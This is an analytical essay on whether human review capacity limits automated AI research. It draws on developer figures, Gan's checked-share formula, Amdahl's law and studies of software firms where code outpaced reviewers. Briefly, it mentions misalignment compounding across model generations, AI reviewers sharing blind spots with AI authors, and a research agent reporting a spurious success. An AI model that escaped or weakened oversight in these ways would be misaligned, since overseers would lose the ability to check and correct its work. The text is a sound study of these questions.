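# Does Limited Human Oversight Slow AI Progress by Itself, or Must the Limit Be Imposed?

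## What happens when AI produces more than people can check

Automated AI research means AI systems doing the engineering and experiments that produce better AI systems. At AI companies, research engineers write training code, watch training runs and fix what breaks, while research scientists choose hypotheses, design experiments and interpret the results. Since about 2025, AI agents have done a growing share of this work. These programs take an instruction, write and run code, read the outcome and continue for hours without a person directing each step. A developer can run thousands of them at once, but it cannot add people who understand the work nearly as fast, and someone still has to check whether the code is right and whether the experiments show what they appear to show.

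Oversight bandwidth is the amount of AI-produced work that the people responsible for it can check in a given time. Both sides agree that it is limited, but they disagree about whether this slows AI progress by itself or whether a limit must be imposed.

One view holds that limited human oversight slows automated AI research by itself, because a developer cannot build on results it has no reason to trust. If engineers adopt a training method that only seemed to work, they waste the computing power of the next training run, and a bug in shared code spoils other people's experiments. Self-interest would then keep a developer from relying on much more work than its staff can check. Such a limit is self-enforcing, meaning that developers respect it without an outside rule because exceeding it would hurt them.

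The opposing view starts from competition. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held with people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. They expected that as AI systems took over more of the research, the process would produce fewer results that people can read and leave less time for review. They also expected competition to drive developers to automate as fast as they could, even if they disliked the effects. This is a forecast, and the participants differed widely on how far automation would go. If it is right, a limit will exist only where someone imposes one through a commitment, contract, law or agreement that holds even when developers would benefit from exceeding it.

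Whether limited oversight slows AI progress by itself depends largely on who is harmed by mistakes. The limit enforces itself only if unchecked work does the developer great harm, soon enough for the developer to connect the harm with the missing check. Those who think the limit must be imposed can grant that mistakes do great harm overall. Their view requires only that at least one developer gains more from unchecked work, on average, than it loses itself, and that other developers feel they must keep up with that developer.

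How urgent this is depends on how much of the work AI already does, and almost all the figures come from the developers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude, the company's AI system, had written more than 80% of the code being merged into its codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In September the company added an R&D Automation Index, one of the measures in its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. By that index, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. It did not work without people in any of the areas measured, and Anthropic's own caveats include the risk of using AI systems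 to evaluate AI-generated work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. OpenAI instead tracks the share of research tasks that its agents finish on their own. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, puts that share in October at 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and at 35% for tasks of four to eight hours, up from 13%. The closest thing to an outside check is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. Anthropic gave METR's researchers access to internal data, then redacted a majority of the evidence they found most informative.

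### Review, verification, use and deployment

Verification means establishing that work is correct and does what its makers intended. Review means that a person or an AI system examines work before a developer accepts it, which may or may not verify the work. Programmers submit a proposed change to code as a pull request, which a colleague reads before anyone merges it. A colleague who skims two thousand lines and approves them has reviewed the change but verified very little. Closer reading can also miss errors. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes at Anthropic. The company found in a retrospective analysis that such a review of every change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service and missed the rest.

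Use and deployment also differ. A developer uses work when it builds on it inside the company, for example by merging code, training the next model with a new method, or picking the next experiment based on what the last one seemed to show. It deploys a system by releasing it to people outside the company. Toner and colleagues found that AI companies often use new models in their own research before releasing them. A developer could therefore check every system thoroughly before deployment and still run its research on unchecked work.

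The question of whether checking holds AI back has three parts: whether review limits how fast developers finish a piece of work, whether it limits what they use, and whether the limit lasts as the volume grows. A yes to one doesn't settle the others. If a team's pull requests wait a week for review, review limits its speed. But the same team may approve changes without checking them properly when a deadline nears, and then review doesn't limit what it uses. A team that merges nothing unread today may stop following that rule once the queue is ten times as long.

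### Waiting, or going through unchecked

If AI output exceeds oversight bandwidth, the excess can wait until someone has time to check it, which keeps the pace below what the machines could deliver. Alternatively, it can be used unchecked, which maintains the pace but lowers the checked share, the fraction of work that people or machines check before use.

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, wrote the checked share as a formula:

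checked share = min{1, m + (1 − m) × V / (κG)}

G is the volume of work that needs checking, κ the human effort each item takes, V the available human capacity, and m the share of checking that machines can do at any volume, for instance by running tests. V / (κG) is the part of the human load that people can cover, and taking the minimum keeps the result from exceeding 1 when people have time to spare. In Gan's illustration, m is 0.2 and people can cover half of the human load, so the checked share is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. If the volume doubles while the staff stays the same, people cover a quarter of the load, and the checked share falls to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4.

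Counting items makes this clearer. The table starts from 100 pull requests a week, and its last row extends Gan's illustration to a tenfold rise in output.

| Pull requests produced | Machines check | People check | Nobody checks | Checked share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 40 | 40 | 0.60 |
| 200 | 40 | 40 | 120 | 0.40 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 40 | 760 | 0.24 |

People check 40 pull requests a week in every row. A developer that holds back unchecked work uses 60 a week, then 80, then 240. Its output keeps rising because the machine checks grow with the volume, though 240 is still well below the 1,000 that its agents could supply. A developer that lets everything through uses all 1,000, including 760 that neither a person nor a machine has checked.

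The formula describes capacity and applies equally to both developers. Gan points out that it omits how often unchecked work is wrong, how reviewers divide their attention, and whether an institution records the problems that people detect. A developer with a checked share of 0.24 that sends its few reviewers to the riskiest changes may therefore do better than one with a share of 0.6 that checks at random.

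Whether the limit lasts depends mostly on m. If volume grows and staff does not, the human term shrinks toward zero and the checked share approaches m. To keep the share at 0.6 through the tenfold rise, a developer would have to raise m from 0.2 to about 0.58, so that machines did most of the checking. Human capacity may even fall. Gan argues that people learn to judge work by doing it, so firms that give beginners' tasks to AI train fewer future reviewers. The loss would appear only when that cohort would have become senior. Gan presents this as an untested prediction.

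Reviewers can also respond to a long queue by looking less closely. The work is still reviewed without delay, but each check establishes less. In the formula, κ falls and the checked share rises, which is one reason not to treat a high checked share as verification. Gan found evidence consistent with this at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. The number of reviews there has kept pace with submissions since 2021, at about four per paper, but reviews have grown shorter since a peak in 2022, and reviewers' confidence has fallen. One conference is limited evidence, and its reviewers, unlike a developer's engineers, do not have to deal with the consequences of what they approve.

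### How one slow step caps the whole

For work that does wait, Amdahl's law gives the effect on pace. The computer architect Gene Amdahl made the argument in 1967 about machines with many processors. Anthropic applies it to organisations, and reports that human code review has already become a new bottleneck inside the company. The law reads

S = 1 / ((1 − P) + P/s)

where P is the part of the work that speeds up, s the factor by which it does so, and S the gain for the whole. Take a project of 100 hours in which writing and running code takes 90 and review takes 10. If AI makes the 90 hours' work ten times faster, it takes 9 hours. Review still takes 10, and the project is done in 19 hours, about 5.3 times faster than before. At a hundredfold speed-up the total is 10.9 hours, a gain of about 9.2. Even if the machines needed no time at all, the ten hours of review would remain, so the gain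 never exceeds 10.

The slow step in AI research could just as easily be waiting for experiments to finish as human review, and outsiders have trouble telling which it is. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been growing since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate, while staff who used the company's most capable internal model put their own productivity at around 12 times what it would be without AI. By Amdahl's formula, a twelvefold gain that yields 1.9 overall would mean that only about half of the process has sped up. Both numbers are uncertain, since the staff gave theirs in informal polls and interviews, and METR thinks AI accounts for a majority of the acceleration rather than all of it. METR's researchers saw no convincing evidence of significant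 bottlenecks within the next twelve months in algorithmic progress, training compute, experiment compute or data, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That list does not name human review, and METR cautioned that it might be missing some bottlenecks.

Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company thinks this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. If each line still took an engineer as long to review as it did before, such an increase would be possible only if review had taken up an eighth of the working day or less in 2024. A commenter on METR researcher Thomas Kwa's post about these figures made a stricter version of this argument. If work other than coding previously took half of people's time, and research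 needs coding and other work in fixed proportion with no wasted code, then faster coding can at most double the amount of code. The eightfold increase therefore suggests that review took little time to begin with, or that people now spend less effort on each line, either because the automated reviewer has taken over some of the checking or because nobody does it. Anthropic's figures do not distinguish between these explanations.

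Amdahl's ceiling also holds only as long as the developer does the review. In the 100-hour project, if the other work is done ten times faster, skipping review cuts the total from 19 hours to 9 and raises the overall speed-up from 5.3 times to about 11. If the other work is done a hundred times faster, skipping review cuts the total from 10.9 hours to 0.9 and raises the overall speed-up from about 9 times to about 111. Review took a tenth of the project's time originally, but it takes more than nine tenths in the hundredfold case. As the machines get faster, skipping review therefore saves a larger share of the project's time, provided that the unchecked work is good enough to build on.

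## The argument that developers cannot use what they cannot verify

Skipping review saves time only if the unchecked work is good enough to build on, and people who expect the limit to enforce itself doubt that it is. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Unchecked research output is worth little to a developer, because a wrong result misdirects later work and wastes scarce computing power.
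2. Checking research takes human time and judgement.
3. Human time for checking grows far more slowly than AI output.
4. So the pace of AI research stays tied to human checking, without any rule.

### Who holds which part

The argument combines parts from different sources. The part about human time comes from *When AI builds itself*, which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote for Anthropic. They expect engineers to stop writing code once Claude's is as good as theirs, and to review it instead. If the engineers then review more slowly than Claude writes, human review "will become the bottleneck to AI development". This is a conditional forecast about AI development as a whole. They also report that code review has already become a bottleneck, but this covers only one kind of work at one company, and they don't say how long changes wait or how much faster Anthropic would move without the wait.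 They suggest that organisations may get better at finding and removing such bottlenecks, and they don't conclude that the pace of development will stay tied to review.

In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), an essay in his newsletter Interconnects, Nathan Lambert makes a broader argument about research. Lambert, who has trained language models, expects AI systems to become central to building AI, but he thinks progress will look more linear than exponential. He argues that thousands of agents cannot all contribute usefully to one problem, because they resemble one another and depend on human supervision. A researcher gains a great deal from running three or four agents, and some people can get more out of thirty or forty, but few could think up three hundred tasks a day. Supervision here mostly means finding worthwhile work for the agents, before anyone checks a result.

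Lambert also notes that research leaders decide which projects get computing power, and he doubts that any company will hand billions of dollars' worth of it to agents working end to end. He thinks this friction will never disappear, though he doesn't consider it substantial. It doesn't support the claim that developers cannot use what they cannot verify, because a developer that could verify every result instantly would still have to choose among projects.

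The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor come closest to saying that companies will limit AI out of self-interest alone. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they predict that companies will always be tempted to let AI complete larger tasks on its own, and that the resulting risks will "act as a natural check against ceding too much control". They expect market forces to provide most of that check, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to make business sense.

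However, their claim is about companies that deploy AI, and they don't consider the speed of progress in AI methods directly relevant to AI's effects on society. A later guide on their AI as Normal Technology site extends this to AI systems that improve themselves. They also note that regulation often enforces the safety limits on adoption, as when the US Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices. Their best commercial example is self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo overtook the more aggressive Cruise. But they attribute much of Cruise's decline to the loss of its licence, so a regulator helped cause an outcome that they credit mainly to the market.

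### What a wrong result costs

OpenAI's description of research gives some support to the premise that unchecked output is worth little. Researchers design an improvement, write evaluations, build the infrastructure to test it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and put the successful ideas into a core training run. Capabilities advance when all of these steps succeed, and a failure at any of them can hold up the rest. But OpenAI doesn't estimate how far such a failure sets research back, and whether the premise is true depends on that.

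One objection is that research tolerates many errors. Favaro and Clark describe most progress in AI as incremental: researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Most of the computing power goes to this kind of work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. If a bad idea fails in a small experiment, the developer loses only that experiment. The next trial checks the idea, so nobody has to verify it before moving on.

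This works only for errors that developers can notice. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a tool that the health-records company Epic built to predict sepsis. It seemed highly accurate in the company's validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics to treat sepsis. This information made the tool look accurate on the validation data, but it would not be available in time for a real prediction. A research agent that made the same mistake in an evaluation would report a success, and the error would carry over into every later experiment that relied on the evaluation.

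Even when AI agents report a result honestly, it may not hold in other settings. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Success was measured by how much of the gap they closed between the performance of the weak supervisor and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. But the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models, so a developer that adopted the method because of the 97% figure would have overestimated how well it worked.

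The premise therefore looks strongest for work that many others rely on, such as evaluations and shared training code, where an error can spread before anyone notices it. It looks weak for a single small experiment. Nobody can say which case is typical without figures on how often agents make hidden errors.

### Whether checking needs people

In September 2026 OpenAI reported that over half of the four-to-eight-hour research tasks its agents had completed successfully in the preceding six months had involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI takes this as a sign that agents still need significant steering, especially on harder tasks. Redirecting an agent is a form of checking, since it means someone judged that the agent was going wrong. But the figure doesn't show whether anyone examined the finished result, and nearly half of the successful tasks involved no intervention.

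OpenAI also used an AI classifier to decide whether each task had succeeded, and dropped tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Results that are hard to verify are the most likely to need a person, so the figure may understate how much human judgement the full range of work requires. OpenAI found that its agents' success rates generally rose from January to July at several levels of task difficulty. But a task can count as a success even if a person intervened, so the rise doesn't show that the agents needed people less.

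Favaro and Clark list knowing which results to trust among the things that people still do better than Claude. They also have some evidence on research judgement more generally, from 129 moments in real sessions when an Anthropic researcher had pursued a direction that turned out to be a detour. They showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked what to do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared the model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the comparisons, and the best model of April 2026 won 64%.

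These were moments when the person had chosen badly. In a second set of 127 moments, where the person had made a strong choice, the models won only about 20% of the time. Claude was also the judge, so the test partly assumes the disputed ability to assess research.

The best objection to the premise comes from one of the futures that Favaro and Clark describe, in which AI systems design their own successors and the availability of computing power sets the pace. People in this scenario put most of their effort into oversight and verification, but their checking doesn't slow the research. Favaro and Clark don't say whether this is because AI systems have become good enough to do the checks that the next step depends on, or because the research proceeds before the checks are finished. They do warn that rare cases of misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions, could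 compound as models build their successors and become harder to understand. They regard this future as plausible, but think it more likely that people will continue to set research directions and judge results for now.

Lambert would reply that research judgement is unusually hard to automate. In Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* (2025), he contrasted it with the board game Go, where the AI system had to deal only with the game and winning was easy to recognise. AI research has no such simple test. He doubted, for instance, that AI supervision could have caught the kind of change in tone that made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users. A reader commented that the forecast Lambert was criticising, *AI 2027* by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, assumed that AI systems would come to beat people at all of research, including the messy parts, without assuming that research was simple.

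So the dispute is about whether judgement will be automated, and Lambert has partly changed his view since then. By March 2026 he expected AI systems to take over much of basic model research, including some decisions about model architecture. He still thought the final bottleneck would be the intuition of the best few researchers and the time needed to run experiments.

### Whether human time can keep up

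Growth figures favour the self-enforcing view. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, or about 1.4 to 1.7 times in six months. The share of OpenAI's research computing used to run coding agents internally grew a hundredfold in the six months before July 2026. But that share started from a small base, and computing use is not a direct measure of finished work.

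OpenAI's comparison of working time is more useful. Before June 2026, its agents' total running time was lower than its research staff's working time. By mid-August, the agents were doing 3.1 workdays for each human workday, or about 25 hours of running time per eight-hour day. A researcher who spent half the day checking would have just under ten minutes for each hour of agent running time. That might be enough to read a short report, but probably not to find a hidden error in an evaluation.

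Human checking capacity can jump, though. An engineer who used to review code one day a week and now does nothing else has five times as much time for it. This increase can happen only once, and engineers may spend the freed time on other work. For example, several OpenAI teams that held office hours for researchers with failing experiments saw attendance fall as agents took over the troubleshooting. One team ended its sessions and worked on other improvements to its systems.

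A more serious objection is that people don't always have to check AI work item by item. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer overseeing the work estimated that it would have taken a person four years. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the fixes the engineer read, but the drop in errors was evidence about the whole batch, and observing it would have taken no longer if there had been 8,000 fixes. This works where someone can measure the outcome that matters, but no comparable count shows whether a new training method will help the next model.

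Narayanan and Kapoor favor methods of this broader kind, such as audits, monitoring and automatic stops, over requiring a person to approve every action an AI takes. They argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that in most settings such approval removes much of the benefit of automation, so it either becomes a formality or loses out to a less safe competitor. This is a problem for the self-enforcing view, because the scarcer human time becomes relative to output, the more a developer gains by dropping the check. The premise that checking can't keep up therefore supports the prediction that research will slow down only if developers refuse to go ahead without checking.

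### Limits that could bind before review

Even if people must check the work and cannot keep up, something else may run out first. Cunningham and colleagues name five inputs that could hold back AI research: human labour, computing power for experiments, computing power for running AI agents, data, and computing power for training. Review counts as human labour in their model and has no term of its own. They ask when progress would accelerate by itself, meaning that better AI would speed up further improvement even if the number of people and chips stayed the same. On their simplest calibration this happens if

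return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of better algorithms on AI capability > 1

They estimate the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate the effect of better algorithms on capability at about 6.5, measuring capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. The remaining term must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

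The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and Anthropic staff reported that a recent model had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think that the fourfold figure is an overestimate, that the calculation is very rough, and that the gain per point is increasing.

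On these numbers, AI research would not be accelerating by itself even if people could check every result immediately, so it would be wrong to credit human oversight for the absence of runaway progress. Slow review may still be limiting the productivity gain, but the model cannot separate its effect from those of other causes.

The resources needed for verification do enter their analysis in another way. They expect AI to help more with improvements that take few resources to verify, such as making a trained model run faster, than with ones that take many, such as designing a new architecture. The improvements that are harder to verify then limit overall progress, as in Amdahl's law. If a system needs two processes that start out using equal amounts of compute, and AI improves only one of them, overall efficiency can at most double. Skipping human review doesn't by itself remove this limit,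 because an agent still has to test whether its changes helped to determine which ones to keep.

Computing power is the most obvious alternative to review as the limit on AI progress. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August 2026, the computing it allocated to reinforcement-learning work on models of that class fell by 59.2% in a week. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. Researchers evidently had other uses ready for the chips, as one would expect if chips were scarcer than ideas. But the chips could have been just as busy if nobody was checking the substitute experiments, so the episode can't show how much review was slowing the company down.

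Data could also run short. Lambert argued in Interconnects that progress comes more from better data than from new algorithms, and that finding better data depends on people exploring and building intuitions. This constraint is partly a need for human judgement and partly a shortage of data that more checking would not relieve.

Progress may also be limited by how hard it is to divide research among many agents. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Phil Trammell, head of economics at the research institute Epoch AI, points out that two teams that discover the same algorithm have achieved no more than one. Extra researchers help only if they can do different useful things at the same time and combine the results. Some steps also have to wait for others. A robot factory could not double its productivity in ten minutes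 however many engineers it hired, because they would need several rounds of finding, making and testing improvements. Even perfectly reliable agents would face this limit. Trammell doesn't claim that it will prevent or even delay an explosion in AI progress. That depends on how quickly the tools for coordinating agents improve, which researchers have barely studied.

These limits would leave different traces inside a company, and different things would relieve them:

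| Limit | What a developer would see | What would relieve it |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | Finished work waits for a reader | More reviewers, better automated checks, or skipping the check |
| Computing power | Planned experiments wait for chips | More or faster chips |
| Data | Models stop gaining from more training on similar material | New or better data |
| Dividing the research | Added agents repeat one another's work | Better coordination tools |
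| Allocation by research leaders | Promising projects wait for a decision | Different priorities |

Outsiders mostly see the pace of new models, which any of these limits could slow, so a slowdown alone doesn't show that review caused it. It would be better evidence if a developer sped up after adding reviewers while its chips, data and agents stayed the same. Anthropic's report of a code-review bottleneck is stronger evidence than a slowdown because it comes from inside a company, but it shows only that code changes wait for review there, not that the wait slows the next model.

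### What unchecked work has to be worth

Even if review limits progress before anything else does, the conclusion holds only if developers wait for review, and the premise that unchecked work is "worth little" is too weak to show that they would. Once agents have produced a result, adopting it takes almost no human time, so a developer does better by using unchecked work if it brings even a small gain on average. The limit therefore enforces itself only if the harm from wrong results outweighs the benefit of right ones, which would make unchecked work worse for the developer than no work at all.

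## What software firms did when code outran reviewers

Ordinary software firms have already had to choose between holding back unchecked work and using it, because coding agents raised their output faster than their reviewers could read it. Their systems record every change, comment and approval, so researchers can measure what the firms did. At most of the firms measured, the extra code waited while more people moved into review. At one company whose output grew much faster, the code also waited at first, but then a growing share skipped human review.

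### Firms that let the code wait

The largest body of evidence comes from Fiona Chen and James Stratton, economists at Harvard, who use records from Jellyfish, a company that sells software for monitoring engineering teams. According to TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI di programmazione, Harvard*, they used direct measures of use and activity on GitHub, a platform that hosts code, to date each firm's adoption of AI tools. Their difference-in-differences method takes the change at a firm after it adopts coding agents and subtracts the change over the same months at firms whose use of agents did not change. This removes the effect of anything that influenced all firms equally.

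Chen and Stratton have expanded their paper as new data came in. Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026) describes a version with data up to March 2026. Firms produced 30% more lines of code after adopting agents, but the rate at which they completed whole features showed no statistically significant change. The share of pull requests that reviewers sent back for corrections nearly doubled. The average time from submitting a pull request to merging it rose from 7.03 to 10.48 days, according to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*. Chen and Stratton updated the paper on 14 November, and the newsletter writer Chris Woodruff discusses the new figures in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026).

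| After firms adopted coding agents | Data to March 2026 | Data to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms in the sample | over 700 | 655 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Finished work | no significant change | +13.7%, borderline |
| Delay per pull request | +49% (until merged) | +56.1% (until approved) |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |

The most important change is in finished work, which Chen and Stratton measure by the tasks teams mark as resolved in Jira, a task-tracking program. Agents now seem to produce some extra software, though finished tasks grew little more than a third as fast as pull requests. In the earlier version, Chen and Stratton had suggested that the bottleneck might shrink if AI code improved enough to need less checking, but five more months of data show no sign of that. The two versions measure the delay differently, so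 49% and 56.1% aren't strictly comparable, but review was clearly still much slower than before agents arrived.

Changes waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer to start, and the review itself then took 58.5% longer. Chen and Stratton argue that AI-written code needs substantially more correction, so each change takes more of the reviewer's attention. In Gan's formula for the share of work that gets checked, the volume of work G and the effort per item κ both rose.

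Firms responded by raising V, the human capacity. Chen and Stratton estimate that labour spent on coding fell by 22.7% and review labour rose by 43.4%. Since the volume of code rose by 44%, each line received about as much review labour as before. This comparison is rough because the percentages are separate estimates with their own errors, but it is consistent with reviewers leaving more comments and asking for more corrections.

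The extra reviewing hours came at least partly out of coding, and firms have a limited number of coding hours to move. If every hour that left coding went into review, coding must have taken about two thirds of the combined hours before agents arrived. A firm that stopped writing code by hand could then roughly triple its reviewing hours. If the volume of code rose more than threefold, the firm would have to hire, read faster or read less. Hiring helps slowly, because 82.8% of reviews came from people who already knew the code, and new employees don't. Automated review had taken over little of the work by March 2026. About 80% of the firms used some form of it, but Infobae reports that AI agents left only 23% of the review comments and took part in 10.8% of pull requests.

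Slow review probably doesn't explain the whole gap between code and finished software. Jellyfish described a preliminary version of the study, covering 100,000 engineers at 500 companies, in which coding had become faster but firms shipped no more features. Jellyfish also reported that pull requests were moving through its customers' systems faster at the time, so the gap existed before review slowed down. It suggested that coding had never been the slow step for many teams, which also have to settle requirements, design the software, test it and coordinate. Jellyfish has an interest in that explanation because it sells tools for finding slow steps. But the explanation is consistent with the later finding that older AI assistants, which complete code as a person writes it, had essentially no effect on resolved tasks.

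The November paper also warrants caution because it is a working paper that hasn't been peer reviewed. Firms chose when to adopt agents, and 95% of the sample had done so by March 2026, so there are few firms to compare the late adopters with. Woodruff adds that firms that pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most, and that the paper has no data on outages. He had written days earlier that most teams would end up approving code without reading it. The study persuaded him that the typical firm puts more effort into reading code, and he was also struck that bug reports per developer hadn't risen significantly.

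Woodruff now worries about the future because of a simulation at the end of the paper. If review continues at its current pace, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as much as coding does, output rises by 341.4%. Woodruff expects managers to see the difference as output lost to careful review, and he expects some of them to loosen the rules for approval so that review looks faster. But the larger increase depends on faster review still catching what slow review catches. A firm that simply stopped reading the code would gain the speed but would learn only afterwards how quality had changed.

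### How little of the extra code reached users

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, traced the same loss from a line of code to a published program. They combined GitHub records of more than 100,000 developers with Microsoft's internal data on AI tool use. They compared each developer who adopted a tool with one who had been about as active in the same calendar week a year earlier, because many apparent non-users today may be using AI privately. The multiples below compare output after adoption with what it would have been without AI, for a developer who had adopted autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work on their own.

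| Stage | Output as a multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Most of the shrinkage happens before review. The multiple falls from 17.3 for lines of code written to 2.5 for pull requests submitted, perhaps because agents write longer code for the same change. Review can explain only part of the later fall, from 2.5 to 1.3, because other steps also stand between a change and a release. The number of releases is also a crude measure, since a developer who puts twice as many improvements into each release would show no increase.

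Demirer and colleagues summarize the pattern with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which measures how well one can stand in for the other. If the elasticity is high, a firm that is short of people can compensate with more AI code, but if it is zero, the firm needs the two in fixed proportion and extra code is useless without extra people.

A simplified illustration, which is not one of their estimates, shows how restrictive 0.25 is. Suppose AI code and human effort count equally towards output:

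output = (½ × A^(−3) + ½ × H^(−3))^(−1/3)

A is the amount of AI code and H is the amount of human effort. Both start at 1, so output does too. The exponent −3 is (0.25 − 1) / 0.25, where 0.25 is the elasticity. If human effort stays the same, doubling AI code raises output by 21%, and increasing it tenfold raises output by about 26%. As A grows without limit, its term shrinks to zero and output approaches a ceiling of the cube root of 2, or about 1.26. With an elasticity of 1, doubling the code would have raised output by 41%, and there would have been no ceiling.

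The ceiling is lower than the doubling that Amdahl's law gives when AI speeds up half of the work. Under Amdahl's law, people can spend the hours they save on coding on other steps, such as review, while human effort is fixed in the illustration. The ceiling also depends on the weights. If human effort counted for a quarter instead of a half, output could rise by at most 59%.

Demirer and colleagues use a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with new human effort, so the gain from AI shrinks from one stage to the next. With equal weights throughout, unlimited AI code would raise output by 26% at the first stage, 10% at the second and less than 5% at the third. The measured gains are larger and fit a model in which agents also help at the later stages, for instance by preparing whole pull requests.

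Demirer and colleagues derived the value of 0.25 from the same shrinking gains that it describes, so it isn't independent evidence of a human bottleneck. It is better read as a summary of how little extra code has been worth so far without extra people. The human effort in their model also includes deciding what to release, not only review. Their data on releases come mainly from public projects and leave out most software that companies write for their own use.

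The study also covered four large marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new apps grew in most of them from mid-2025, but the total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any. Either the additional apps were poor or people had trouble finding them, and the data can't show which. Either way, a firm gains little by rushing more software past its reviewers if people won't use it. This would give some commercial firms a reason to leave review as it is, apart from fear of mistakes.

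### The company that went round its reviewers

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized company that sells software to businesses set its engineers the goal of doubling their productivity with AI within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied its internal records but took no part in the analysis.

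The engineers reached the target in the tenth month. Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. He and colleagues compared how each developer's output changed after first using AI with how output changed over the same months for coworkers whose use stayed the same. In their main estimate, AI multiplied output by about 1.5 at the level of use reached by April 2026. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, and productive developers may use them more.

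The total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times its level then. At first, pull requests took longer to merge. He et al. measured the time from a developer's first commit to the merge. The 90th percentile, which the slowest tenth of pull requests exceed, rose through 2025 to about 66 hours and then fell in early 2026.

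The overall delay fell because the company sent a smaller share of its changes through human review, not because reviewers became faster. For pull requests on which a person had written at least one comment, the same figure was about 63 hours before the surge, peaked at about 114, and was still around 73 in 2026. Before the mandate, up to 48% of merged pull requests had received a human review with a comment, but by the end only about 21% had. He and colleagues conclude that the company kept pace "by routing work around human review". Late in the period, it began to approve changes automatically after an AI review.

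Over the whole study, the share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. The number of pull requests tripled, so the counts moved differently from the shares. The following table uses the shares that He and colleagues report to give approximate counts for every 100 pull requests at the start. The counts are approximate because the shares and the volumes don't use exactly the same starting months.

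| | At the start | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed | 11 | 99 |

People at the company reviewed more than twice as many changes as before, and the number they commented on rose by about two thirds. But the number of changes that no person reviewed rose ninefold. Most of the additional human reviews were approvals without comment. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled.

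The company would look almost unchanged by Gan's measure. If an AI review counts as a check, at least 89% of pull requests had some check at the start and at least 84% had one at the end. But an AI review differs from a colleague's, and an AI reviewer may share the blind spots of the AI system that wrote the code. An engineer who approves a change without comment may have read it carefully and found nothing wrong, and He and colleagues could not tell such approvals from careless ones.

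Human review at the company became rarer for code in general, not just for AI-written code, as the AI-written share of pull requests climbed to about 90%. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were as likely to get a human review as the rest, and took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to the merge.

### Whether the missing reviews mattered

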